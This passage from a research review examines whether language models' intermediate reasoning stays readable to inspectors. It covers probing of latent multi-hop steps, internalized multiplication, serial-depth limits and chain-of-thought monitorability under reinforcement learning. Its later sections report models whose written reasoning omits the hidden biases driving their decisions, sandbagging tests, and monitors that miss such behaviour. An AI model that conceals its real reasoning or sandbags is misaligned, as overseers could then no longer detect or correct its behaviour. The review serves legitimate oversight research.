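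| Stage | Questions the model can answer | Entity readable when the first fact is practised | Entity readable when the first fact is isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Mostly those in the training data | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| First generalization | Also new combinations of practised facts | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Second generalization | Also questions that begin with an isolated fact | 99.9% | 99.8% |

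In the first stage, the intermediate entity was readable 92.1% of the time, although the model could answer almost no new two-step questions. A transformer of this kind processes text from left to right, so its activity at "mother" is the same whether the question ends there or continues with "employer". The training data included the one-step question of who Amir's mother is, so the model had to be able to produce "Leila" at that position. The name was therefore readable there whether or not the model used it for anything else.

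Ye and colleagues also say that the two kinds of fact were about equally readable in the second stage, although the model could use only the practised ones as a first step. This looks doubtful from the table, where the figures are 98.8% and 81.3%. A second method supports their claim better. They inserted the activity into another question and let the model's remaining layers process it before decoding, and the figures were then 99.9% and 98.6%.

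A causal test tracked the model's ability much better. The researchers took the activity at "mother" in the question about Amir and inserted it at the same position in an unrelated question, such as where someone's neighbour was born. If the activity represents Leila in a form the model can use, the model should give Leila's birthplace. This almost never worked during memorization, but it worked in the middle layers once the model could generalize. Over the same period, the model's representations of an entity became more alike across questions, so the upper layers could treat "Amir's mother" and "Omar's neighbour" in the same way if both were Leila.

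### A readable step that became unreadable

One of Ye and colleagues' smaller experiments bears most directly on the inspectability claim. They removed the one-step versions of the practised facts from training, so the model still had to answer where Amir's mother works but was never asked who she is. Training still included the isolated facts in one-step form. Their answers came from the same set of entities as those of the practised facts, so the model could have used the same readable code for both. The researchers then tested the model on the missing one-step questions.

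Early in training, the model answered some of these questions correctly, which suggests that it represented intermediate entities in a form its output step could read. Its accuracy on them soon fell while its accuracy on new two-step questions kept rising, so the middle step became less readable even as the inference improved.

The evidence is one experiment on a small model in an artificial world. The researchers inferred the loss of readability from the model's answers to one-step questions, not from a probe trained on its activations. A linear probe might still have found Leila in a form that the output step could not read.

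The result also depended on the training data. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed the one-step form of only some of the practised facts and kept it for others with the same answers. The model then learned to answer the missing one-step questions at about the same time as it learned to generalize. It seems that the middle step stayed in a readable form when enough of the training required the model to output it, and shifted to a less readable one when little did.

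### Answers that appear before the middle step

Large models can sometimes answer multi-step questions without writing anything first. The post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested this with questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died?" Gemini 3 Pro, an older Google model, got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

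These models may not follow the order found in the invented worlds. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how two fully trained models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, handle questions with two to four steps. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the activation stands for. For each question, they recorded the first layer where each entity was readable.

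Among questions where both the final answer and the first intermediate entity were readable in Llama 3, the answer appeared at an earlier layer in 37.2% of two-step, 46.0% of three-step and 69.8% of four-step questions. This should not happen if the model always works through the steps in order. Liu and colleagues suggest that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them.

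On average, the answer to four-step questions in Llama 3 became readable at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. The entity still came first for two-step and three-step questions, and for questions of every length in GPT-J. Patchscopes can also produce common names, such as those of countries, by chance when it reads early layers. When the researchers filtered out the least relevant output, the answer still came first for four-step questions in Llama 3, but one of the filters shrank the gap to less than a fifth of a layer.

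An early answer might also have little influence on the model's final output. Liu and colleagues tested this by disrupting early-layer activity at the last words of the question, where the answer first appeared. In GPT-J, this lowered the probability of the correct answer more than disrupting activity at the subject did. In Llama 3, it had a much weaker effect than disrupting activity at the subject, even though the answer came first on average for four-step questions in that model. The early answer may therefore be partly a by-product, at least in Llama 3, the stronger model.

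Liu and colleagues examined each model at only one point, so their results don't show a change during training. But the results do mean that researchers can't assume a model uses entities in the order they become readable.

### Inspecting a correct inference with an unreadable step

An inspector might look for "Leila" in a model's activations to check whether the model worked out where Amir's mother works or memorized the answer. This check can be wrong in both directions. During memorization, Leila is usually readable from the activations even though the model does not use that information, so the inspector would wrongly conclude that the model made the inference. In the experiment without the one-step facts, the model makes the inference but can no longer name many of the intermediate entities, so the inspector might wrongly conclude that the model had memorized the answer or taken a shortcut.

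An intermediate entity that the logit lens fails to detect may still be readable by other methods. The logit lens tests whether activity resembles the model's output code for Leila, but the upper layers can use any code that is consistent across questions. Inserting the activity into other questions can reveal what it represents without assuming a particular code. Comparing activity across questions can also help, because questions that share an intermediate entity should produce similar activity.

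However, both methods start from a guess about the middle step. Ye and colleagues knew every fact in their invented world, so they could collect all the questions that go through the same entity and calculate what the model should output after each patch. Someone inspecting a large model may not know which considerations led to a decision, or how many there were, and these methods are much less useful without a specific step to test.

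A model's design may also affect how recognizable its middle steps are. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that passes its activity through the same four layers twice, so both passes use the same weights. They compared the activity for an intermediate entity at layer 5 with the activity at layer 1 when the same entity was given directly as input. The similarity was 0.81 in this looped model and about 0 in the standard model, on a scale where 1 means that two patterns point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The looped model could also use many of the isolated facts as second steps. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this similarity makes an unknown middle step easier to discover, but an inspector could at least look for the step in a form that the model also uses for its input.

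## Multiplication learned with written steps that are then removed

In Ye and colleagues' invented world, a middle step became harder to read because training rarely required the model to name it. Stepwise Internalization is a training method that deliberately removes the middle steps from the model's written output. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained language models to write out their steps, then gradually deleted the steps from the training examples until the models answered directly. They wanted faster answers, but the method is also a clean test of what happens to a computation when the model stops writing it out, because the researchers decide which steps disappear and when. They don't have that control when written reasoning gets shorter by itself during reinforcement learning.

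### Deleting the steps one token at a time

Deng and colleagues use the example of 12 × 34. On paper, a person might multiply 12 by 4 to get 48, multiply 12 by 30 to get 360, and add the results to get 408. The model learns to write the same steps, but with the digits of every number reversed, so the problem becomes 2 1 × 4 3. Reversing the digits makes them easier to predict. Training goes through seven stages.

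| Stage | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

Let x be the problem, y the answer and z₁, …, z_m the tokens of the written steps. Training starts by minimizing

−log P(y, z₁, …, z_m | x)

which is small when the model gives the correct steps and answer a high probability. Once s tokens are gone, the loss is

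−log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)

and when s reaches m, only the answer is left. The number of deleted tokens grows steadily:

s = ⌊Δ × t / T⌋

Here t is the number of training updates so far, T is the number of updates in an epoch, Δ is the number of tokens to delete per epoch, and the brackets mean rounding down. Deng and colleagues mostly used Δ = 8. The written steps for multiplying two nine-digit numbers take 246 tokens, so at that rate the last token is deleted during the 31st epoch.

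Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and training was fragile. In a run with seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell to zero before it recovered. To make training more stable, Deng and colleagues did two things. After every deletion, they reset the optimizer, which scales each weight change using a record of earlier ones. About 2% of the time, they also deleted at least one token more than the schedule required, which gave the model early practice at the next stage. Accuracy did not fully recover when they left out either remedy, or when they deleted 16 tokens per epoch. Even with both remedies, one of two nine-digit runs failed, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

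Deleting the steps from the end instead of the beginning also worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that this is because the model can spread the work of the first steps over all the positions of the problem, while the last steps depend on earlier ones and so must be computed in the few positions left before the answer.

### How much the models absorbed

Deng and colleagues compared models that write all the steps, models trained while the steps were gradually deleted, and models trained on answers alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The word problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions.

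| Model and task | All steps written | Steps gradually deleted | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4 by 4 digits | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 by 5 digits | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-2 Small, 7 by 7 digits | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 by 9 digits | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, word problems | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium, word problems | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, word problems | 74% | 31% | 28% |
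| Mistral 7B, word problems | 68% | 51% | 38% |

On nine-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small lost almost no accuracy and answered about 11 times faster than when it wrote the steps. The model trained on 808,000 of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, so it can't have done this by storing answers, which is the explanation Logan's theory of practice might suggest.

Gradual deletion worked less well on the word problems, although their written steps are only about 20 tokens long. Phi-3 was the best of the four models when it could write out the steps, but with gradual deletion it scored only three points higher than with training on answers alone. So neither the length of the steps nor the model's skill at writing them predicts how well it will learn to work without them. A plausible reason is that multiplication follows the same procedure every time, while each word problem needs its own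 sequence of operations. Similarly, Shiffrin and Schneider found that people automated a task only when its rules stayed constant.

When multiplying eleven-digit numbers with some of the written steps removed, GPT-2 Small still got more than 70% of the answers right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote every step. It failed once all the steps were removed, and arranging them as a tree of smaller sums did not help.

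### A network small enough to take apart

Deng and colleagues list the loss of readable steps as a drawback of their method and suggest that probes might recover them. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), including Deng and Shieber, followed this suggestion in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication*. They trained a network from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers, removing the written steps on the same schedule. The network had two layers and four attention heads, the smallest design for which the method worked, and it solved every test problem. A network of the same design trained only on answers solved less than 1%, and so did a twelve-layer network trained that way.

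To see what the network has to compute, call the digits of the first number a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃, starting from the units, and those of the second number b₀ to b₃. The digits of the answer are c₀ to c₇. Each of them depends on a running sum:

S_k = (the sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k) + the carry from S_{k−1}

The last digit of S_k is c_k, and the rest is the carry. For 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the first three digits work out as follows.

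| Digit | Running sum | Written digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ (units) | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 | 0 |
| c₁ (tens) | 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16 | 6 | 1 |
| c₂ (hundreds) | 3 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 = 19 | 9 | 1 |

The middle digits of the answer are the hardest because they depend on many pairs of digits from different places in the problem. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the problem at a time, the successful network's scores for the output digits changed as the arithmetic requires. In the answers-only network, several of the expected effects on the middle digits were missing.

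### How the network finds the hundreds digit

The network prepares for the hundreds digit long before writing it. As it reads the second number and starts on the answer, each head in the first layer attends to just one digit from each number. The result stays in the activations at that position, where the second layer can fetch it later. Bai and colleagues averaged the attention patterns over 1,000 test problems and found the pairs that the hundreds digit needs at these positions, among others:

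| Position | Pairs stored there | In 8331 × 5015 |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ | 3 and 5 |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁, a₀ and b₂ | 3 and 1, 1 and 0 |
| c₀ | a₁ and b₀, a₀ and b₁ | 3 and 5, 1 and 1 |

The last row shows one benefit of writing the answer backwards. The network has already written the units digit when it reaches the hundreds, and it uses that digit's position as extra storage.

When the network is about to output the hundreds digit, two heads in the second layer attend to these three positions and a few others. Together they collect every pair that matters except a₀ and b₀, which can affect the hundreds digit only through the carry. Bai and colleagues are not sure how the network obtains that pair. After the second layer's attention but before its MLP, a linear probe can estimate the running sum, which is 19 in the example. The same kind of probe made much larger errors on the answers-only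 network.

The network still has to turn 19 into the digit 9, and the way it encodes digits suits this. Its final activations represent a digit n mostly through six functions:

1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ

This is a Fourier basis, a set of waves that can be added together to make more complicated patterns. The two functions with a 10 in them place the digits around a clock face with ten hours, where 9 and 19 share a spot. The next two do the same on a clock with five hours, and the last one separates even digits from odd ones. The even digits form one pentagon in a three-dimensional plot, and the odd digits form another parallel to it.

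The six functions explain a median of 84% of the variation across digits in the network's input codes and 99% in its final activations. They would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers, so the pattern is real, but weaker in the input codes than 84% suggests.

### Why the reconstruction succeeded

The network seems to use a different method from the one it used to write out. The written steps multiply all of 8331 by one digit of 5015 at a time, giving row totals such as 41,655 and 83,310. The attention patterns instead gather the digit pairs for one column of the answer at a time. Bai and colleagues did not test whether the activations also contain the row totals. But an inspector who saw the written steps early in training, and later searched only for the numbers in them, could have missed the running sums that explain the network's answers.

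The researchers found the running sums because they knew the mathematics, much as Ye and colleagues knew every fact in their invented world. Anyone can calculate S₂ for any pair of numbers, so researchers can easily produce the thousands of labelled examples a probe needs. The study is good evidence that reasoning absorbed from text can remain legible to researchers, but it covers only a tiny network and an algorithm that people already understood.

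Some parts of the account are also better supported than others. Changing the problem's digits causally tests what the answer depends on, while the attention patterns and the probe only show where information is available. Bai and colleagues describe the work as a partial reverse-engineering, and they traced which digits the network brings together in more detail than how it multiplies them.

Bai and colleagues' best check of their explanation was to use it to repair the network that had failed. When trained on answers alone, that network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits in between. It got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers. They then trained the same small network on answers with an added penalty when two heads in the second layer did not predict the running sum. It reached 99% accuracy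 without seeing any written steps. Its attention patterns were similar to those of the network trained with written steps that were then removed, although one head attended to all the relevant digits at once.

Two layers were therefore enough to do the multiplication without written steps. The steps guided the network during training, and without them it got stuck on a partial solution. A model that needs to write out its reasoning while it learns a task may not need to do so afterwards, so early dependence on written steps is poor evidence that the model will keep writing them.

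### How many steps fit into one pass

Training can absorb only a limited amount in this way, because a forward pass runs through the layers once. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes a token and reads it back. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations between two points that people can read, such as written tokens. It is measured in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing as the model.

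Operations that can happen at the same time count as one level of depth. Adding four numbers takes two levels, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and applies a ReLU, for a depth of 2. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies a ReLU, for a depth of 4. The output unit multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3, so the total is 9.

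Google's Gemma 3 models have a calculated depth of at most 4,490 for the version with a billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These are upper bounds because nobody knows the shallowest possible circuit. The bound grows slowly with the length of the text. For the smaller model, it is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text raises the bound by 8.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for standard transformers:

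depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ T + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations per token in each layer, and the logarithms are rounded up. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, 768 activations and room for 1,024 tokens, which gives about 800. Writing out 246 tokens before answering gives the model 246 additional passes of up to that depth. Deleting them takes all of those passes away.

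Deng and colleagues attribute GPT-2 Small's failure on eleven-digit numbers to the model's limited capacity, but serial depth was probably not the limit. All 121 digit products in such a problem can be computed at the same time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1984 result that multiplication circuits need a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits. Eleven digits should therefore need barely more depth than nine. Given how easily the shorter runs collapsed, a failure of training seems at least as likely, although a 12-layer transformer may not be able to implement a circuit that exists in theory.

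The limit should matter more for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a standard form of planning, in which each action changes the situation for the next. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve such problems in general. A model with limited depth should then struggle to do much planning in a single pass, however it was trained, and would have to write out some of the plan. But the argument concerns general solutions to arbitrarily large problems, so a model might still make short plans in a single pass, or use shortcuts it has learned for familiar situations.

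Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, point out that Stepwise Internalization makes a model do more with its existing serial depth but does not increase that depth. Depth therefore limits how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it out, though two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much unwritten reasoning they do. This limit has risen slowly. Among open-weight models that write out their reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a serial depth above 17,000 on their version of the measure, which counts operations slightly differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues'.

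### Models that reason in hidden states

Other methods raise the cap by replacing written steps with internal vectors, as in the models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied. In Coconut, the best-known of these methods, the model feeds the last layer's activity back to the first layer without converting it to words, so each hidden step adds the depth of a full pass. A model that took 1,000 such steps would have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single pass.

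So far, researchers have mostly tested these methods on small models, and more hidden steps do not reliably improve the answers. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined six models based on GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion weights, all of which take a fixed number of hidden steps. The models often reached the right answer partway through and then changed it to a wrong one. Chen and colleagues trained a small program to predict when further steps would stop helping. On one set of arithmetic problems, stopping early raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 Coconut model from 71.7% to 78.9%.

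They also decoded the hidden steps of a Coconut model on logic puzzles and found several candidate conclusions at each step, with varying support. When they made the model convert one early step into its single most likely word, it took much longer to reach the answer. Disturbing the hidden state by a similar amount did much less damage. This suggests that a hidden step can hold useful alternatives that one word cannot express, so translating each step into its nearest word would give an inspector an incomplete account. However, training can also make such steps easier to read. *MUX* (2026) describes a method that trains each hidden step to represent several pieces of text at once, and probes could recover interpretable reasoning from the resulting steps.

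A design from August 2026 combines hidden steps with ordinary text on a larger scale. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, trained models with a billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. At each token, the model's input is

(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

where h is the last layer's activity at the previous token, e is the code for the token just written, and W_H and W_G are learned weights. The function σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the written token acts as a filter on the hidden activity. The models performed about as well as standard ones trained on 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning.

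Wang, Cai and colleagues note that this design does not increase the total number of serial steps, since a standard model also runs through all its layers for every token. But more information carries over from one pass to the next, because a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds at most about 16 bits, while the hidden activity is a long list of numbers. Sheffield and colleagues count the design as very deep because a chain of reasoning can now run through the whole text without depending on the words.

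Looped transformers, such as the one that Zhang and colleagues trained on two-step questions, are a more moderate change. Repeating layers multiplies their depth by the number of repeats. In September 2026, Kahn reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had used this technique in part of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessor.

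Astra's written reasoning is also substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible cause but say the evidence is unclear. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping is the cause and argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Training two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, would help separate these explanations.

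## How written reasoning changes over reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes responses with correct answers more likely. Because the reward usually depends only on the answer, the reasoning can get longer, get shorter or stop affecting the answer without anyone intending it. In Deng and colleagues' method, by contrast, people choose which written steps to delete.

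### Reasoning that grows and then shrinks

In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) describe a pattern that looks a lot like human skill learning. They used reinforcement learning to train several language models on one kind of task at a time: multiple-choice questions about code, grade-school math problems or common-sense questions. They measured reasoning length and answer accuracy throughout training.

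At first, the reasoning grew longer without improving accuracy. Then length and accuracy rose together until accuracy peaked and the reasoning stopped growing. Finally, the reasoning became shorter while accuracy held steady. The trained models also kept their accuracy when the researchers switched the written reasoning off.

Singh and colleagues match these phases to the "four stages of competence", an account of learning that resembles Fitts's stages. In this account, people are first bad at a task without realizing it, then realize it, then do the task well with conscious effort, and finally do it well without effort. They interpret written reasoning as serving as the model's working memory and shrinking once the skill has moved into long-term memory.

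Two other results seem to support this reading, but both have simpler explanations. Correct reasoning became rarer as the models answered more questions correctly. However, reasoning that skipped steps was counted as incorrect even if the remaining steps were right, so this result may largely reflect the shortening. The models also got rapidly worse at tasks they weren't training on once their reasoning had peaked. This might mean that the new skill was narrow, like Anderson's compiled rules, but models often forget other skills during narrow training, whether or not they have internalized reasoning.

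The evidence for the pattern itself is also thin. Singh and colleagues present their results in graphs and give almost no numbers for accuracy or length. Their two lists of models differ. One includes GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, while the other includes GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with 23 billion. The main curve combines results from several models and tasks. Each run lasted 100 iterations, with measurements every 50 steps. If a step is the same as an iteration, each run had at most three measurements, which is too few to show four phases.

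It would be most informative to compare accuracy without reasoning before and after training. If a model could already answer most of the questions directly, switching its reasoning off would do little harm at any stage. Singh and colleagues tracked this accuracy but don't report the figures, so it is unclear how much computation moved from the text into the model. They acknowledge that length is only a surface measure and that short reasoning does not guarantee internalization.

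### Other reasons for shorter reasoning

Developers sometimes reward short reasoning directly. *Learning When to Stop* gives two examples.

A 2025 paper describes training the model Kimi k1.5 with a penalty for the longer responses among several to the same problem. The ThinkPrune method cut off responses at a maximum length and gradually lowered that limit. Singh and colleagues mention no length penalty and rewarded only correct answers.

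But some training methods favour short answers even without a penalty. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, analysed PPO, one of the methods that Singh and colleagues used. For a response of T tokens, the loss that PPO tries to lower is roughly proportional to

−R / (T × (1 − λ))

Here R is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, and λ is a setting below 1 that controls how far back through the text credit for the answer extends. With λ = 0.95 and R = 1, a correct response of 100 tokens has a loss of −0.2 and one of 400 tokens has a loss of −0.05, so training favours the shorter one. For wrong responses of the same lengths, with R = −1, the losses are 0.2 and 0.05, so training favours the longer one. If a model mostly fails at first and mostly succeeds later, its responses should therefore get longer and then shorter,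 even if it still needs its written reasoning just as much.

To test what happens when a model keeps failing, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The loss fell as the responses grew longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes a similar bias in GRPO, another method that Singh and colleagues used. GRPO divides the credit for a correct response equally among its tokens, so each token gets more credit in a short response than in a long one.

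This bias could produce the whole rise and fall that Singh and colleagues saw. It doesn't explain why their models stayed accurate without written reasoning, and that accuracy is better evidence of internalization than the shortening is.

Average length can also fall because a model makes fewer mistakes. On one set of math problems, Fatemi and colleagues found that the same DeepSeek model used an average of 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. If its accuracy rose from 50% to 90% and these two averages stayed the same, its overall average would drop from about 7,500 tokens to 4,300. But this can't explain shortening after accuracy has levelled off.

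In other training runs, reasoning length doesn't rise and then fall, so models don't always reason more briefly as they become skilled. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that models trained without length limits often drift towards long reasoning in which many tokens contribute little. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), response length under GRPO stayed level briefly and then fell almost to zero.

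### Text that stops doing any work

Written reasoning can also persist long after the model stops needing it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful responses, including sentences that did not contribute to the success. Suppose a model is rewarded for approving loan applications from Canadians. Early in training, responses that mention the applicant's nationality may lead to the right decision more often, so training makes such remarks more common. Later, the model may learn to use the nationality without mentioning it. The remarks then no longer increase the reward, but they don't reduce it, so they can remain.

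A model's written reasoning may never mention the real reason for its decision. If a hidden rule rewards approving people with negative incomes, the model is unlikely to write that a negative income is a good sign. It is more likely to reach the rewarded decision while discussing something else, and training then reinforces that discussion.

In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers trained a chat model with 7 billion weights on loan decisions with simple hidden biases. The model learned to decide entirely by attributes such as nationality or gender but rarely mentioned them as reasons. In a later test, it mostly made the same decisions when it had to answer immediately.

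A length penalty would probably remove much of this leftover text, along with any clues it still held for an observer. It might also lead the model to compress its reasoning into fewer words that are harder to understand.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured more directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 40 tasks and compared its reasoning before and after training. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at each token and compared the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full text. If the probability is 0.9 at every cut, causal importance is zero. If it stays near 0.1 until the last few steps, causal importance is high. They also measured sufficiency, which is how often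 a second model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had nearly settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. When the model learned to manipulate matrices, for example, its accuracy improved while its reasoning turned into a vague plan with no intermediate results.

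On many of these tasks, the written steps may never have mattered much. Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where causal importance and sufficiency both ended below 0.15, these models were about five percentage points more accurate on average than the ones trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. Tasks that started with low scores also rarely improved. The results show some loss of reliance on the text during training, but in many cases the models relied on it little to begin with.

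Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This fits poorly with the stages-of-competence account, because the model came to depend more on its written reasoning where it had learned the most. Perhaps these tasks were too hard to do without written steps, or training stopped before the model could internalize those steps.

Cutting reasoning short can also make it look less important than it is. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models lost almost no accuracy when researchers kept only the first three-quarters of their reasoning, and nearly half of their correct solutions survived with only the first quarter. The later text may have repeated or checked a conclusion the earlier text had reached. Such redundancy could lower Yu and colleagues' scores, but it can't explain scores near zero, which require the answer to be settled from the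 start.

Some tasks should resist internalization however long training lasts. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theorem about tasks it calls maximally serial. If someone replaces a model's reasoning on such a task with text that doesn't depend on the reasoning's content, accuracy falls to what a fixed number of forward passes can achieve, however the model was trained. This limit is closely related to the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive from serial depth.

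### Scoring what a reader can detect

An observer may be able to tell what is driving a model's behaviour without a complete record of its reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI developed tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), and Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of them in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). They give the example of a model that skips 2 × 2 = 4 while writing out a long multiplication. A reader who knows the answer can still follow the reasoning, so shorter reasoning can be just as monitorable.

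In most of these tests, a second language model acts as the monitor. In some, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint at an answer, and the monitor judges whether the reasoning shows that the addition influenced the model being tested. In others, the monitor looks in the reasoning for a valid route to a correct solution, or for signs of misbehaviour such as cheating on a programming task.

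The score combines two rates:

monitorability = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

Suppose a hint changed the answer in 100 responses and had no effect in another 100. If the monitor flags 60 of the first group and clears 90 of the second, the score is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its true-negative rate is 0, and one that flags half the responses at random scores 0.25.

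In practice, nobody can be certain whether a hint caused a particular answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) shows that the usual correction for this uncertainty can overstate a monitor's detection rate. Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. Out of every 100 B answers given with the hint, at least 60 are due to it. If the monitor flags 45 of the 100, the correction assumes that all 45 are among those 60, which gives a detection rate of 75%. But 40 of the flags could be on answers the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 5 of the 60, or about 8%.

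A similar problem made monitorability appear to drop late in one of OpenAI's large training runs, on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Guan and colleagues found that by then the prompts hardly affected the model's answers, so the monitor had almost no sandbagging to detect, and the test was counting ordinary errors as sandbagging the monitor had missed. They now use some of the responses to check that a prompt has an effect and the rest to calculate the score. After this change, there was too little valid data to report a score from about step 600 onwards.

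### Monitorability over 800 training steps

Earlier studies, including *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning and then levels off or declines. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated how this depends on the training data. They trained Qwen3-4B and a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Both models already wrote long reasoning before this training. The training data consisted of mathematics, code, science, instruction following (tasks that require a response to meet stated constraints), or mixtures of these.

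The table gives the change in the score, averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

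Only training on mathematics led to a later decline, and even then the score stayed 0.07 above where it started. The decline may be partly an artefact. Xiong and colleagues measured the early gain up to the highest score in the first 300 steps, and later changes from that peak. The highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, so this method exaggerates the early gain and makes later training look worse.

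However, the averages obscure some drops in monitorability. Qwen3-4B, for instance, became considerably harder to monitor on the code and sandbagging tests when it was trained on science. Models that became more accurate also didn't reliably become easier to monitor.

Instruction-following data seemed to help even late in training. After 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, Xiong and colleagues trained the models for another 600 on instruction following alone. Qwen3-4B's highest score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for the model trained without such data, although the extra steps make the comparison somewhat unfair.

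Checkpoints with higher scores tended to produce less varied responses, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that a narrower set of reasoning patterns is easier to monitor. In these checkpoints, the reasoning and the answer also attended more to the prompt, while the answer often attended less to the reasoning, so the gains don't seem to come from answers that rely more on the reasoning. This explanation is tentative because these are correlations, and attention doesn't show what a model uses.

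If this explanation is right, the monitorability score could rise for a superficial reason. The tests put a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. A model that attends closely to its prompt may mention more hints, even if its answer depends no more on its written reasoning than before. Xiong and colleagues checked for this by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability usually changed their answers more often. The relationship was less consistent in the DeepSeek model.

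Xiong and colleagues found that longer reasoning was not easier to monitor. When they trained the DeepSeek model on mathematics, its average monitorability score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. Training on easy problems also gave a higher score (0.39) than training on hard ones (0.21), the opposite of what one might expect if models hid more of their reasoning as tasks became easy for them. But these tests mostly measure whether a model reveals the influence of a hint, which may not change in the same way as the steps it writes to solve a problem.

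### Training that restores monitorability

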